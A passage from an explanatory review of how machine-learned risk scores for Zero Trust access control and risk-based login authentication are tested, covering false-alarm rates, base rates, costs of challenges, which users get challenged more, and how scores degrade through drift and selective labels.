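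The labels may instead have come from the simulation, since the paper also describes the high-risk records as the four attacks. That would be better, but the researchers would still have designed both the attacks and the signals used to detect them. They decided that a thief uses a foreign address at unusual hours, and they chose signals that respond to those two things. In their data, nearly every stolen key was used from an unfamiliar address. A real thief might rent a server near the victim, but the data would include that case only if the researchers had thought to simulate it.

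### Do the precision and the false-alarm rate fit together?

Pandey and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6.7 per cent, which fell to 4.1 per cent after some corrections. Whether 6.7 per cent can describe the same decision as the precision of 94.4 per cent is a matter of arithmetic. Take 1,000 requests with the dataset's share of attacks, so that 150 are attacks and 850 are not:

| | Calculated from 94.4% precision | Calculated from 6.7% false alarms |
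|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, at 91.2% recall | 137 | 137 |
| False alarms | 8 | 57 |
| False-alarm rate | about 1% | 6.7% |
| Precision | 94.4% | about 71% |

It cannot, and 6.7 per cent is not the share of alarms that were false either, since that would be 5.6 per cent. One explanation is that the higher rate counts challenges issued by the complete risk score, while the precision is for the Isolation Forest alone. In that case, if the complete score detects the same share of attacks, nearly three challenges in ten would go to legitimate users, even though the dataset has far more attacks than a working network would.

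About 38 per cent of the false alarms involved users travelling abroad. Another 31 per cent came from programs that install new software automatically and make requests much faster than a person, and 21 per cent came from administrators doing maintenance after hours. The corrections are mostly administrative: users announce their trips, programs get their own scoring settings, and administrators register maintenance periods in advance. All three causes are plausible in a real company, but the percentages depend on how many trips, programs and after-hours maintenance sessions the researchers simulated.

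Pandey and colleagues themselves call their figures "indicative" and name testing on outside data as the most pressing next step.

### Learning to imitate a formula

Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained the learned layer of ZT-DAC, the system for solar plants and batteries, to predict the output of a fixed formula instead of a label. They generated the requests from a table of what each role may do. In one illegitimate request, a homeowner tries to set the grid voltage, which only the grid operator may do. In another, a service company with the right permissions presents an expired certificate.

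The researchers compared three methods that combine decision trees. The best, a form of gradient boosting, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the formula's scores, with a mean error of about 2 points on a scale of 100. The other two accounted for 78 and 76 per cent, with mean errors of about 3 points. Even a 2-point error can matter, because the reported figures imply that the formula's scores have a standard deviation of only about 8.5 points, and the system refuses any request below 85. A request that the formula scores at 84 gets through if the model overestimates that score by 1 point or more.

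An enterprise that has the formula could run it directly instead of using a model that imitates it. Imitating it is useful if the formula is slow or needs information that is unavailable at the moment of access, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not test such a case. They accurately describe their result as a measure of how well the model approximates the reference score.

The formula may also add little to the rules in the first layer. The four signals that most influence the learned score are address reputation, time of day, recent denials and request rate, the same four that the hand-weighted score uses. If both layers respond to the same evidence, they will probably miss the same attackers.

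Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not report how the two layers perform together, so their tests do not show whether the learned second layer improves decisions. The combined result cannot be calculated from the separate counts. The first layer's test has 2,313 illegitimate requests and the second's has 2,182, so at least 131 requests must have different labels in the two tests. It is also unknown how many of the 234 illegitimate requests that the learned layer accepted would have failed the first layer's rules. The researchers acknowledge that protection against these errors depends on the first layer.

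### Common mistakes in security machine learning

Problems like these are widespread in computer security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences for ten such pitfalls. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. In 90 per cent, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and in 73 per cent the model had benefited from information it would not have in practice. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment.

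One of their experiments shows that a complex model can perform well on a dataset simply because the dataset is easy. Kitsune is an intrusion detector that calculates 115 features for each network packet and feeds them to a group of neural networks. Its creators had tested it on a recorded infection with Mirai, a program that takes over household devices. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in each ten-second window and raises an alarm if the number is outside the normal range. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the rule detected 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 per cent. The simulated attack had changed the volume of traffic so much that counting packets was enough to detect it.

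The researchers argue that a test needs a simple method for comparison. They do not claim that the rule would work on a real network. For EAZTF, the obvious comparison is the weighted sum with its two thresholds but without the Isolation Forest. If this simpler version did as well, the enterprise could drop the Isolation Forest.

Even an established dataset may be unrealistic. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared three synthetic datasets of network traffic with recordings from a university and an internet provider. In most of the statistics, the two real networks resembled each other and the synthetic datasets resembled each other, but the two groups differed clearly. A detector with nearly perfect results on the synthetic traffic may therefore do much worse on real traffic.

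Pandey and colleagues suggest the widely used CERT Insider Threat Dataset as one of their next tests. It contains simulated emails, logins and file accesses from an invented organisation. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), it has no irregularities in identity-management systems, which are among the signs an access system most needs to recognise. The dataset also predates many records that companies now keep, such as chat threads. It would provide independent labels, but it would not be a very realistic test of stolen cloud credentials.

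Fixing the threshold before the test is an easy way to keep researchers from adjusting it until the results look good. In *SecureBank*, Biao (2025) built a Zero Trust risk score for banking and weighted a missed fraud 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. He chose the threshold on one part of the data, froze it, and evaluated it once on another part with 56,962 transactions. Only 99 of those transactions were fraudulent, so a few more or fewer detections would noticeably change the measured recall. Biao limits his claims to the risk score and does not extend them to the whole architecture.

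### A test with real company logs

Prototypes tested on real enterprise data are harder to find. Bradatsch and colleagues measured only the speed of their trust score for company networks, which the previous section described. The most informative test comes from a system that Google has used since 2018 to search its internal logs for suspicious employees and hijacked accounts (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). The system ranks events and people for human investigators but doesn't decide access.

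Facade looks for access that does not fit a person's work. One neural network summarises the employee, mainly through the colleagues they meet, review code with or share a manager with. Another summarises a document, database table or internal website through the people who have recently used it. Training places the two summaries close together if the access is normal, and the distance between them is the risk score. Google has few labelled attacks, so the developers treat logged accesses as harmless and create suspicious examples by pairing employees with other people's accesses.

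For the test, 15 Google employees played attackers for two weeks. They looked for confidential information unrelated to their own work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research, and chose their own methods. Investigators later identified 980 log events from these attacks. The training data ended 90 days before the exercise, so the model could not have learned from the attacks. The rest of the logs came from the ordinary work of more than 100,000 employees, about 10 billion events a year.

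Investigators would have had to check 3 events in every million, or roughly 80 a day, to reach the highest-ranked attack event. To reach attack events in three of the four target areas, they would have had to check 1 in 10,000, or thousands a day. Kantchelian and colleagues considered this too much work and instead ranked people by their activity over seven days. With ten people checked per day, the system found three or four of the 15 attackers.

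That is a recall of 20 to 27 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for EAZTF on generated records. The tasks and the permitted numbers of false alarms differ, so these figures do not show which model is better. Google limits checks to ten a day, so less than 0.01 per cent of the workforce is reviewed each day. At EAZTF's implied false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, 10 billion events a year would produce more than 250,000 false alarms a day.

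Even this test favoured the system in some ways. The organisers told the volunteers to look outside their normal work, which is the behaviour Facade detects. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files relevant to their own job. They also assumed that investigators would recognise every attack they were shown. Google has published the model's code but not its logs, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

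Other companies also lack labelled attacks. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system in which investigators rank warning signs from "Somewhat Good" to "Extremely Bad". The system combines these rankings with an anomaly score, because harmless activity, such as using a company VPN that few people use, can look unusual. Like Facade, it passes high scores to analysts instead of refusing access.

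### Testing online services from the outside

Large online services score the logins of many millions of people but publish little about their methods, so outsiders can only study them by creating accounts, changing the circumstances of a login and observing the response. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2019), in *Is This Really You?*, tested Amazon, Facebook, GOG.com, Google, iCloud, LinkedIn, Steam and Twitch this way. They invented 28 people and created 224 accounts for them, 204 of which remained available for the tests. Between December 2017 and March 2018, a program logged in and browsed as each person in 20 sessions, typing and pausing irregularly to pass as human. These sessions gave every account a baseline of logins from Cologne.

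The researchers then changed only the internet address. GOG.com asked for further proof even when the new address belonged to the same building. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn did so for a login from Paris but not for one from Frankfurt. The other four did not, even for a login from the United States.

Wiefling and colleagues next tested all 31 combinations of changes to IP address, browser, language, time and screen resolution, using an address change just short of one that had triggered a reaction. LinkedIn asked for proof of identity when the address and any other feature changed. Google often sent a warning email first, and asked for proof when the address, browser and time all changed. At Amazon and GOG.com, only the address seemed to matter. The researchers concluded that services generally give the address the most weight.

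Facebook's results were harder to interpret. It challenged two accounts that had 40 to 50 friends and frequent contact with other users, but not accounts with more friends. The researchers suspected that it protected only users it considered important. Steam, Twitch and iCloud did not react in any way that could be attributed to risk scoring. They may not have used risk scoring, may have used signals outside the test, or may have alerted their staff without informing the user.

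Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, tested Google, Amazon and Facebook again, mainly in November and December 2022. They used only 14 accounts but set them up in different ways. On public Wi-Fi, Google challenged accounts created on a computer, where sign-up required a phone number, but not those created on an Android phone, even if the user had added a number later.

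When a VPN made the user appear in another country too soon to have travelled there, only the accounts created on a computer triggered a challenge. Unexpectedly, most accounts triggered one when the researchers allowed a realistic travel time. One of these realistic trips followed two days without a login, so the break may have contributed to the challenges.

The challenges were sometimes weak. In a location test of an account with no phone number or recovery address, Google let the user supply any number and receive a code there. A thief who knew the password could presumably have given their own number. Google locked the same account out in a later test with an unfamiliar SIM card. Amazon asked users to retype the password and solve a CAPTCHA, which would not stop someone with a stolen password. Facebook either admitted users or blocked them, and told those it blocked that their credentials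 were incorrect. Makowski and Pöhn found no evidence of special protection for important users, but their accounts were perhaps too new to qualify.

The results don't clearly show whether Amazon and Facebook changed their systems between 2018 and 2022 or treated these accounts differently. Makowski and Pöhn ran many tests on the same few accounts, so an earlier login could affect the response to a later one. Wiefling and colleagues reduced this problem by using each trained account for only one or two test logins. Neither study can show whether a learned model or a fixed rule produced the response, or how many real users a service wrongly challenges.

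*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) tested account recovery for users who had lost their password at Google and four other services. It found no risk-based checks in the recovery procedures of Dropbox or GOG.com. The login results from 2022 are almost four years old, and a service can change its scoring at any time without notice.

### Matching the test to the claim

An enterprise that wants to use a learned score needs to know how often it will stop its own staff and miss its own intruders. The test designs differ in how close they come to answering this:

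| Test design | What a good result can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Generated requests and attacks | The system runs and detects the attacks its designers imagined | Error rates with real users and attackers |
| Predicting a formula's score | The model can learn the formula from examples | Whether the formula recognises attacks |
| Volunteer attackers in real logs | How many staged attacks investigators would find with a given number of checks | Detection of intruders who keep to the victim's usual work, or results at another company |
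| Logins to a service from outside | How the service visibly responded to certain changes on certain dates | The score behind the response, or the service's overall error rates |

A closer test would calculate the score for live requests without acting on it, then have people investigate the alarms and a random sample of the requests that raised none. Without that sample, missed attacks would count as correct decisions. Arp and colleagues recommend such manual checks to verify labels. When attacks are rare, though, even a large sample may not contain one, so testers would still need to stage attacks to estimate recall.

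## How often are legitimate users challenged, and which users?

Attacks make up 15 per cent of the records used to test EAZTF, the Amazon design. At a lower, more realistic attack rate, nearly all its alarms would be false.

### Nine attacks among 41,000 false alarms

Suppose an enterprise receives a million requests and ten of them are attacks. That is 1 in 100,000, close to the 1 in 144,000 successful logins that Telenor's security team identified as takeovers. The enterprise's model has the recall of 91 per cent and the corrected false-alarm rate of 4.1 per cent that Pandey and colleagues report for EAZTF. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged request is an attack:

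P(attack | flag) = recall × P(attack) / [recall × P(attack) + false-alarm rate × P(legitimate)]

= 0.91 × 0.00001 / (0.91 × 0.00001 + 0.041 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0002

The model flags about 9 of the 10 attacks and about 41,000 of the 999,990 legitimate requests, so only one flag in 4,500 is correct. With the same detection and false-positive rates on EAZTF's test data, four flags in five would be correct. Even if the model caught all ten attacks, only one flag in 4,100 would be correct.

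For half of its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about 9 of the 999,990 legitimate requests. That false-alarm rate, 0.0009 per cent or about 1 in 110,000, is about 4,500 times lower than EAZTF's.

| False-alarm rate | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 41,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
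| 0.001% | 10 | 48% |

When attacks are rare, the required false-alarm rate is roughly the recall multiplied by the share of attacks. An enterprise with a tenth as many attacks therefore needs a false-alarm rate one-tenth as high.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare an event is when judging a test for it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this idea to systems that search activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson extended the argument in a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

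Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. If ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. An intrusion detection system with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day. Two thirds of its alarms are real if it detects every intrusion, and 58 per cent are real if it detects 70 per cent of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most 2 per cent of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that such a system's usefulness depends mainly on its ability to suppress false alarms.

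Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. He also found that, in published tests, the detectors that looked for unusual behaviour, as many trust scores do, all had false-alarm rates at least ten times what his requirement allowed.

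Axelsson acknowledges that the numbers for the imaginary site are assumptions. He also points out that someone using a stolen identity may leave traces in far more than ten records. Because a Zero Trust policy engine evaluates every request, it has more chances to detect the thief, but also more chances to raise a false alarm about the account's real owner.

The base-rate problem persists in newer systems. Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there is still no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They only later traced the false alarms to the base rate. They recommend accepting them and having analysts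 sift through them, because stricter settings would miss more attacks.

That advice is harder to follow in access control, where a false alarm interrupts someone's work instead of going into an analyst's queue. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. A step-up challenge is another option, since it leaves the checking to the user.

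### Replaying real logins

Researchers can run a risk score over past logins to measure how often users would have been challenged. Wiefling and colleagues did this in two studies with the likelihood-ratio score, which compares a login with the user's own history and with everyone else's.

Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, recorded 9,555 logins by 780 medical students on an e-learning website between August 2018 and June 2020. The Telenor study by Wiefling and colleagues covers about a year, 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. Both studies assume that the attacker already has the password. The attackers differ in how well they imitate the victim:

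| Attacker | What the attacker imitates | Simulation in the Telenor study |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing specific to the victim | Suspicious addresses from around the world |
| VPN | The victim's country, with a popular browser | Known attack addresses in that country |
| Targeted | The victim's likely location, device and browser | The most frequent addresses and browsers among failed logins |
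| Very targeted (Telenor only) | Everything the attacker can learn, perhaps by accessing the victim's device or network | The 87 takeovers that Telenor had detected |

The researchers set each threshold to block a certain share of these attacks, then replayed the legitimate logins in their original order. They scored each login using only the history up to that point and recorded whether the score would have triggered a challenge. If they had used the complete data, later logins would have made a new phone seem familiar the first time its owner used it.

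The next table gives the number of challenges for the median user over twelve logins:

| Share of targeted attacks blocked | Student website | Telenor |
|---|---|---|
| about 99.9% | 5 | 8 |
| about 99.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 | 3 |
| 98% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 |

Wiefling and colleagues conclude from both studies that users are rarely asked for further proof under risk-based authentication. This is fair if the alternative is a second factor at every login, which would mean twelve challenges. However, the average Telenor user logged in only 3.8 times, and the median user was challenged at half of their first four logins when the threshold was set to block 99 per cent of targeted attacks. A median of zero in the table means that at least half the users saw no challenge, but others may have seen several.

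Stopping the last few attackers required many more challenges. With two challenges in twelve logins, the score caught 68 of the 87 real takeovers at Telenor. Catching 72 required seven challenges in twelve logins, and catching 78 required a challenge at every login. Most attackers made less effort to resemble their victims, though, and about 97 per cent of the attacks the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country.

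Two changes that the researchers tested led to more challenges. The first added data on failed logins, so that features common in attacks would raise the score. Challenges increased probably because attackers choose popular browsers, which made legitimate users of those browsers look suspicious. The second change deleted old login records to protect privacy. With less than six months of records and a threshold that blocked at least 99 per cent of targeted attacks, even daily users faced a challenge at almost every login.

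### Why a replay is better evidence than generated data

These challenge counts are better evidence than EAZTF's 4.1 per cent because the users in a replay really did travel, replace their phones and update their browsers. The false-alarm rate therefore does not depend on researchers' assumptions about how often users do these things.

The attacks are less realistic because the researchers assembled all but the 87 takeovers from lists of suspicious addresses and other people's login data. These attacks determine the threshold, so they also affect the number of challenges. A replay also cannot show what users would have done when challenged, such as giving up or calling the help desk.

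These results also do not carry over directly to a workplace. The researchers limit the Telenor results to one country and one type of service. An employee logs in almost every day, often from the same company laptop, and soon has a longer login history than most Telenor customers ever will. This should reduce challenges per login. The students, who also used their website often, received fewer challenges per login than Telenor's customers.

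Continuous checks tend to increase the number of challenges, because they score requests as well as logins. The user in EAZTF's example normally makes 201 requests an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 4.1 per cent, that would mean about eight false alarms an hour if they were evenly spread. However, they would cluster around unusual days, and the policy engine could accept one successful challenge for the rest of the session. The number of interruptions then depends on how long a successful challenge remains valid, which neither replay study tested. Continuous scores also use signals that vary with the user's work, such as the number of records opened, whereas the replays mainly used addresses and browsers.

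### What does a challenge cost the user?

Wiefling, Patil and colleagues measured the burden of a common challenge, confirming a login by email, in *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020). They recruited 592 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had them register on a website and log in. One group received a code in the body of the email, another received it in both the body and the subject line, and a third had to open a link. The analysis covers 451 of the participants.

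The median challenge took 34 seconds. Entering the code or confirming the link took only three to six seconds, and participants spent most of the remaining time waiting for the email and opening it. Everyone passed by the second attempt, and at least 95 per cent of each group passed on the first. Asked for three feelings, participants most often named security and annoyance. Among those who received a link, 15 per cent mentioned feeling anxious, about twice the share in the other groups. The researchers suspect this is because people have learned not to open links in emails. Yet the link protects better against a fake website that relays the victim's entries to the real one, because a user can type a code into the fake site, while the link opens the real one.

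These results probably understate the worst cases. They include only people who completed the study, so they don't measure how many employees would fail a challenge or give up. The participants were also expecting a paid task, and each logged in only once. An employee challenged during urgent work may react differently.

Even so, the median gives a rough idea of the total time involved. If each of the 41,000 false alarms in the first example led to an email challenge, legitimate users would spend about 385 hours on them, or 42 hours for each attack detected. If an analyst instead investigated every flag for ten minutes, the work would take about 6,800 hours. A flag that is correct once in 4,500 times may therefore justify a half-minute check, even though it is close to useless as a reason for an investigation.

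### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether it is good enough depends on the damage an attack would do. Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, propose choosing the response with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the request is an attack, *M* the cost of a missed attack, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal and *C* the cost of the challenge itself. The probability that a challenge succeeds, either by stopping an attacker or by letting the rightful user through, is *ρ*. Leaving aside the privacy costs that the full model includes, the expected costs are:

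allow: *p* × *M*

refuse: (1 − *p*) × *R*

challenge: *C* + *p* × (1 − *ρ*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *ρ*) × *R*

If allowing and refusing are the only options, the system should allow the request when the odds of an attack, *p* / (1 − *p*), are below *R* / *M*. Biao's weighting in SecureBank counts a missed fraud 50 times as much as a false alarm, which would put this threshold at odds of 1 to 50.

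To see how the challenge changes the decision, suppose a missed attack costs $50,000, a wrong refusal costs $50, a challenge costs 50 cents' worth of the user's time, and challenges succeed 95 per cent of the time.

| Probability of attack | Allow | Challenge | Refuse | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 | $3.0 | $50.0 | Allow |
| 1 in 4,500 | $11.1 | $3.6 | $50.0 | Challenge |
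| 1 in 100 | $500.0 | $28.0 | $49.5 | Challenge |
| 1 in 10 | $5,000.0 | $252.8 | $45.0 | Refuse |

If the system could only allow or refuse requests, it would have a single threshold, at odds of 1 to 1,000. Adding the challenge creates two thresholds, at probabilities of about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 54, and a challenge has the lowest expected loss between them. The flagged request from the first example falls in this range, so the system should challenge it rather than refuse it.

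Most of the cost of challenging a legitimate user comes from the risk that she fails the challenge. Her time costs 50 cents, while the 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing her has an expected cost of $2.50. Making the challenge more reliable may therefore save more than making it quicker.

Using the same *ρ* for attackers and legitimate users is a weakness of the formula. A code sent by email may let nearly all legitimate users through and still fail to stop an attacker who tricks the victim into revealing it. An enterprise would need to estimate the two probabilities separately.

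Khadka and Das have not tested their model on real logins. They concede that the costs may be hard to estimate, and suggest giving randomly chosen users different challenges and measuring how many give up on each. The model also needs a calibrated probability, which few risk scores provide. It can allow for rare disasters by giving extra weight to the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent.

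### Which users face more challenges?

The threshold with the lowest total cost can still concentrate false alarms on a small group of users. In EAZTF's simulation, 6.7 per cent of legitimate requests raised false alarms, and travellers accounted for 38 per cent of those alarms. If travellers had made 5 per cent of the legitimate requests, a share chosen here for illustration, about half of their legitimate requests would have raised false alarms, compared with 4 per cent for everyone else.

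In real data, the clearest difference is between frequent and infrequent users. Wiefling and colleagues sorted Telenor's customers by how often they logged in. With the threshold set to block 99 per cent of VPN and targeted attacks, the median daily user faced a challenge at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. The researchers attribute the difference to changes between logins, such as a browser update or a new internet address. The scoring formula also contributes, because it multiplies the score by a factor that is higher for people who log in less often.

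Daily users can face more challenges in total than monthly users, even if they are less likely to be challenged at any given login. A daily user who is challenged at every fourth login gets seven or eight challenges a month, and so loses more time than someone who logs in once a month and is challenged that one time. But according to the researchers, the monthly user may be so surprised by the challenge that she can't complete it.

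New accounts are also challenged more often. With a threshold that blocked 99.5 per cent of targeted attacks at Telenor, users needed eight logins on record before the median challenge rate stayed below 50 per cent. Daily users needed four. New employees will probably have the same problem, although the study did not include a workplace. The researchers reduced challenges with a model that allows higher risk scores for accounts with short histories. They report the share of attacks blocked only across all accounts, so it is unclear how much protection new accounts lost.

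For other groups, the evidence is weaker:

| Group | Evidence of more false alarms |
|---|---|
| Travellers | Simulated by Pandey and colleagues; no rate from real users |
| Automated accounts | Simulated in the same study; no rate from real accounts |
| Night workers | Indirect: the same simulation covers only administrators working after hours. A regular night worker should match her own baseline, but a change of shift may not |
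| VPN users | Makowski and Pöhn triggered challenges at Google with a VPN, on a few test accounts |
| People sharing a connection | Plausible: in rural Myanmar, shop staff set up online accounts for customers, so many accounts begin at one address, as Wiefling and colleagues note |
| People using assistive technology | Plausible but unmeasured in either replay: a score based on typing speed may react to someone who switches between dictation and a keyboard |

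Researchers seldom check whether some groups of users are challenged more often than others. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) found that 38.1 per cent of the studies it examined reported false positives. Only 23.8 per cent addressed ethical practice in machine learning, a category that includes explanations and later audits as well as fairness between demographic groups. Privacy is one obstacle. Telenor collected no demographic data, to protect customers' privacy, so nobody can use its logins to check whether older or disabled customers faced more challenges.

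Once an enterprise has measured a difference between groups of users, it can ease the threshold for the group challenged more often, but this lets more attacks through. Wiefling and colleagues calculate that people who log in less than once a month would have about the same experience as daily users if the threshold blocked 97 per cent of targeted attacks instead of 99.5 per cent. The share of targeted attacks that get through would then be six times as high.

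## Why can a score get worse after deployment?

An enterprise chooses a threshold based on the logins and attacks it knows about at the time. For an individual user, scoring usually improves at first. On the student website, Wiefling and colleagues found that challenges became rarer as the login history grew. Scoring can get worse later because people change how they work, because many of the model's mistakes don't appear in the logs, and because the model's decisions affect the data used to train its next version.

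### An outdated baseline

Suppose the HR employee, who used to open 20 to 30 staff records a day, joins a team that reviews salaries across the company and now opens 60. Her baseline still reflects the old job, so the policy engine flags her ordinary working days. A new tool or a move to remote work can cause the same problem for a whole department at once. *CAShift* (2025), a benchmark for detecting attacks in cloud logs, notes that cloud systems continually receive small software updates, and that the resulting changes in normal behaviour can worsen the performance of trained detectors.

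Researchers call such changes drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. More logins from home would be data drift. It would be concept drift if the company introduced a backup program that copies whole databases at night, because mass copying would no longer be a reliable sign of theft.

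Some of the best measurements of change over time come from network traffic, not access decisions. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) covers 995 days of traffic on a network that connects Czech universities and public institutions and serves about half a million people a day. It compares the first year with the second for 3,541 addresses and other parts of the network. The number of connections changed significantly for 83 per cent of them, and the volume of data for 72 per cent.

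They also trained a forecasting model on the first year and left it unchanged for the next 20 months. Its median error on 40 traffic series rose from 25.5 to 123.9 per cent. On their scale, which ends at 200 per cent, those figures correspond to forecasts that are wrong by factors of about 1.3 and more than 4. The same kind of model, retrained every 30 days on the most recent year, stayed near 29.5 per cent. Many anomaly detectors raise an alarm when traffic differs too much from a forecast, so a stale forecast would probably cause many false alarms. However, Koumar and colleagues measured this decay only in the forecasts, not in anomaly detection.

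Simulations give some idea of the effect on alarms. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees and an infrastructure modelled on Google's. Detectors that compared people, devices and programs with their own baselines raised 317 false alarms a day. A service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday increased this by about a quarter, to 393. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulates a merger or system migration that begins on day 5, 10 or 15. The system raised more false alarms the earlier the change began, but the time needed to detect the malicious insider stayed within limits. In both simulations the researchers chose how much behaviour would change, so the size of the effect may differ in a real company.

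Attacks also change. Canale's complete detection system found 61 per cent of the attacks in three simulated worlds, but only 17 per cent of attacks whose types were not used to tune it.

### Missing and wrong labels

If the policy engine refuses a request, nobody sees what the person would have done with the access. If it allows an attack that nobody notices, the log lists the attack as normal use. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, and the observed cases are not a random sample. Medicine has a similar problem when only some patients, such as those a doctor already suspects of having a disease, get the definitive test.

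A hypothetical example shows how this can hide a decline. An enterprise handles 100,000 requests a month, including 100 attacks. The model refuses 500 legitimate requests a month. In 200 of these cases the user complains and the help desk corrects the record, while the other 300 remain in the log as attacks. The enterprise discovers one in ten of the attacks the model misses. Over the year attackers change their methods, and the number of attacks the model refuses falls from 90 a month to 40.

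| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 90 | 40 |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 60 |
| Missed attacks discovered later | 1 | 6 |
| Measured accuracy | 99.80% | 99.79% |
| True accuracy | 99.49% | 99.44% |
| Measured recall | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| True recall | 90% | 40% |

The model now misses six times as many attacks, but measured accuracy has barely changed. Even true accuracy has barely changed, because attacks are so rare. Recall should reveal the decline, but the enterprise has to calculate it from its own records, which for the later month label 300 legitimate requests as detected attacks and 54 attacks as legitimate use. If the enterprise retrains the model on that month's records, 300 of the 346 examples labelled as attacks will be legitimate requests.

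A bank never learns whether a blocked application was fraudulent, yet banks commonly label blocked applications as fraud when they train the next model. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this practice on more than 500,000 real applications to open a bank account online. The researchers simulated it over four rounds, moving the training period forward by a month each time. They set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent according to the bank's labels. According to the true labels, the rate for older applicants rose from 8 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent in the last. The gap between age groups widened even when each group had its own threshold.

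The bank eventually learns about the fraud it lets through because the losses show up, but an enterprise may never find out that someone used a stolen password to read a file. The enterprise's model can therefore get worse at detecting attacks while also raising more false alarms.

Statisticians can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail here. If the policy engine refuses every request from a certain country, for example, there are no outcomes from that country to weight. The paper proposes using the cases on which experts consistently agree. This could fill some gaps, but it would also copy any mistake the experts share.

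### Decisions that become training data

A score can also change the behaviour it measures. If an analyst gets a challenge whenever she works after 10 p.m., she may start early in the morning instead. Night work then becomes rarer in the logs. An Isolation Forest trained on those logs separates the remaining night sessions in fewer cuts, so it gives them higher risk scores. Colleagues who can't change their hours then face more challenges, although night work is no riskier than before.

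A passed challenge has the opposite effect. In the version of the likelihood-ratio score that Wiefling and colleagues used for Telenor, every successful login adds one to the stored count for its country, browser and other features. A user might have 19 logins on record, none of them from a country that accounts for 2 per cent of all logins. If smoothing gives this country a 0.1 per cent share of her logins, its factor is 20, as in the earlier example. A thief who logs in from there with her usual browser gets a risk score of 8.4, which triggers a challenge. He tricks her into telling him the code and passes. The country now accounts for one of her 20 logins, or 5 per cent, so its factor drops to 0.4. His next login scores about 0.17, well below the threshold of 1, so the system lets him in without a challenge.

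This is the right outcome for a user who has really moved abroad. But a passed challenge is only evidence of identity, and weak evidence if the code came by email, so treating it as proof is a mistake.

In some designs, the threshold depends on past behaviour. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) gives each user a trust score that starts at 0.7 and changes over time, and bases the user's warning threshold on that score. If a higher trust score makes the threshold more lenient, an intruder who avoids alarms can do more without triggering a warning the longer they stay.

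Attackers also respond to the model. Pombal and colleagues simulated this by adding two artificial features to the bank data. These made fraud in one group of applicants easy to detect during training but were useless afterwards. The best models relied on the two features and failed to learn some of the useful patterns in the real ones, so they became less accurate and less fair between groups when the two features stopped working.

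### Shorter windows and scheduled retraining

An enterprise can keep a baseline current by deleting old data sooner, but users then face more challenges, as the Telenor replay showed. According to Wiefling and colleagues, three months of login history could be enough against attackers who do not try to resemble the victim. They recommend keeping six to 12 months to stop a high share of more capable attackers.

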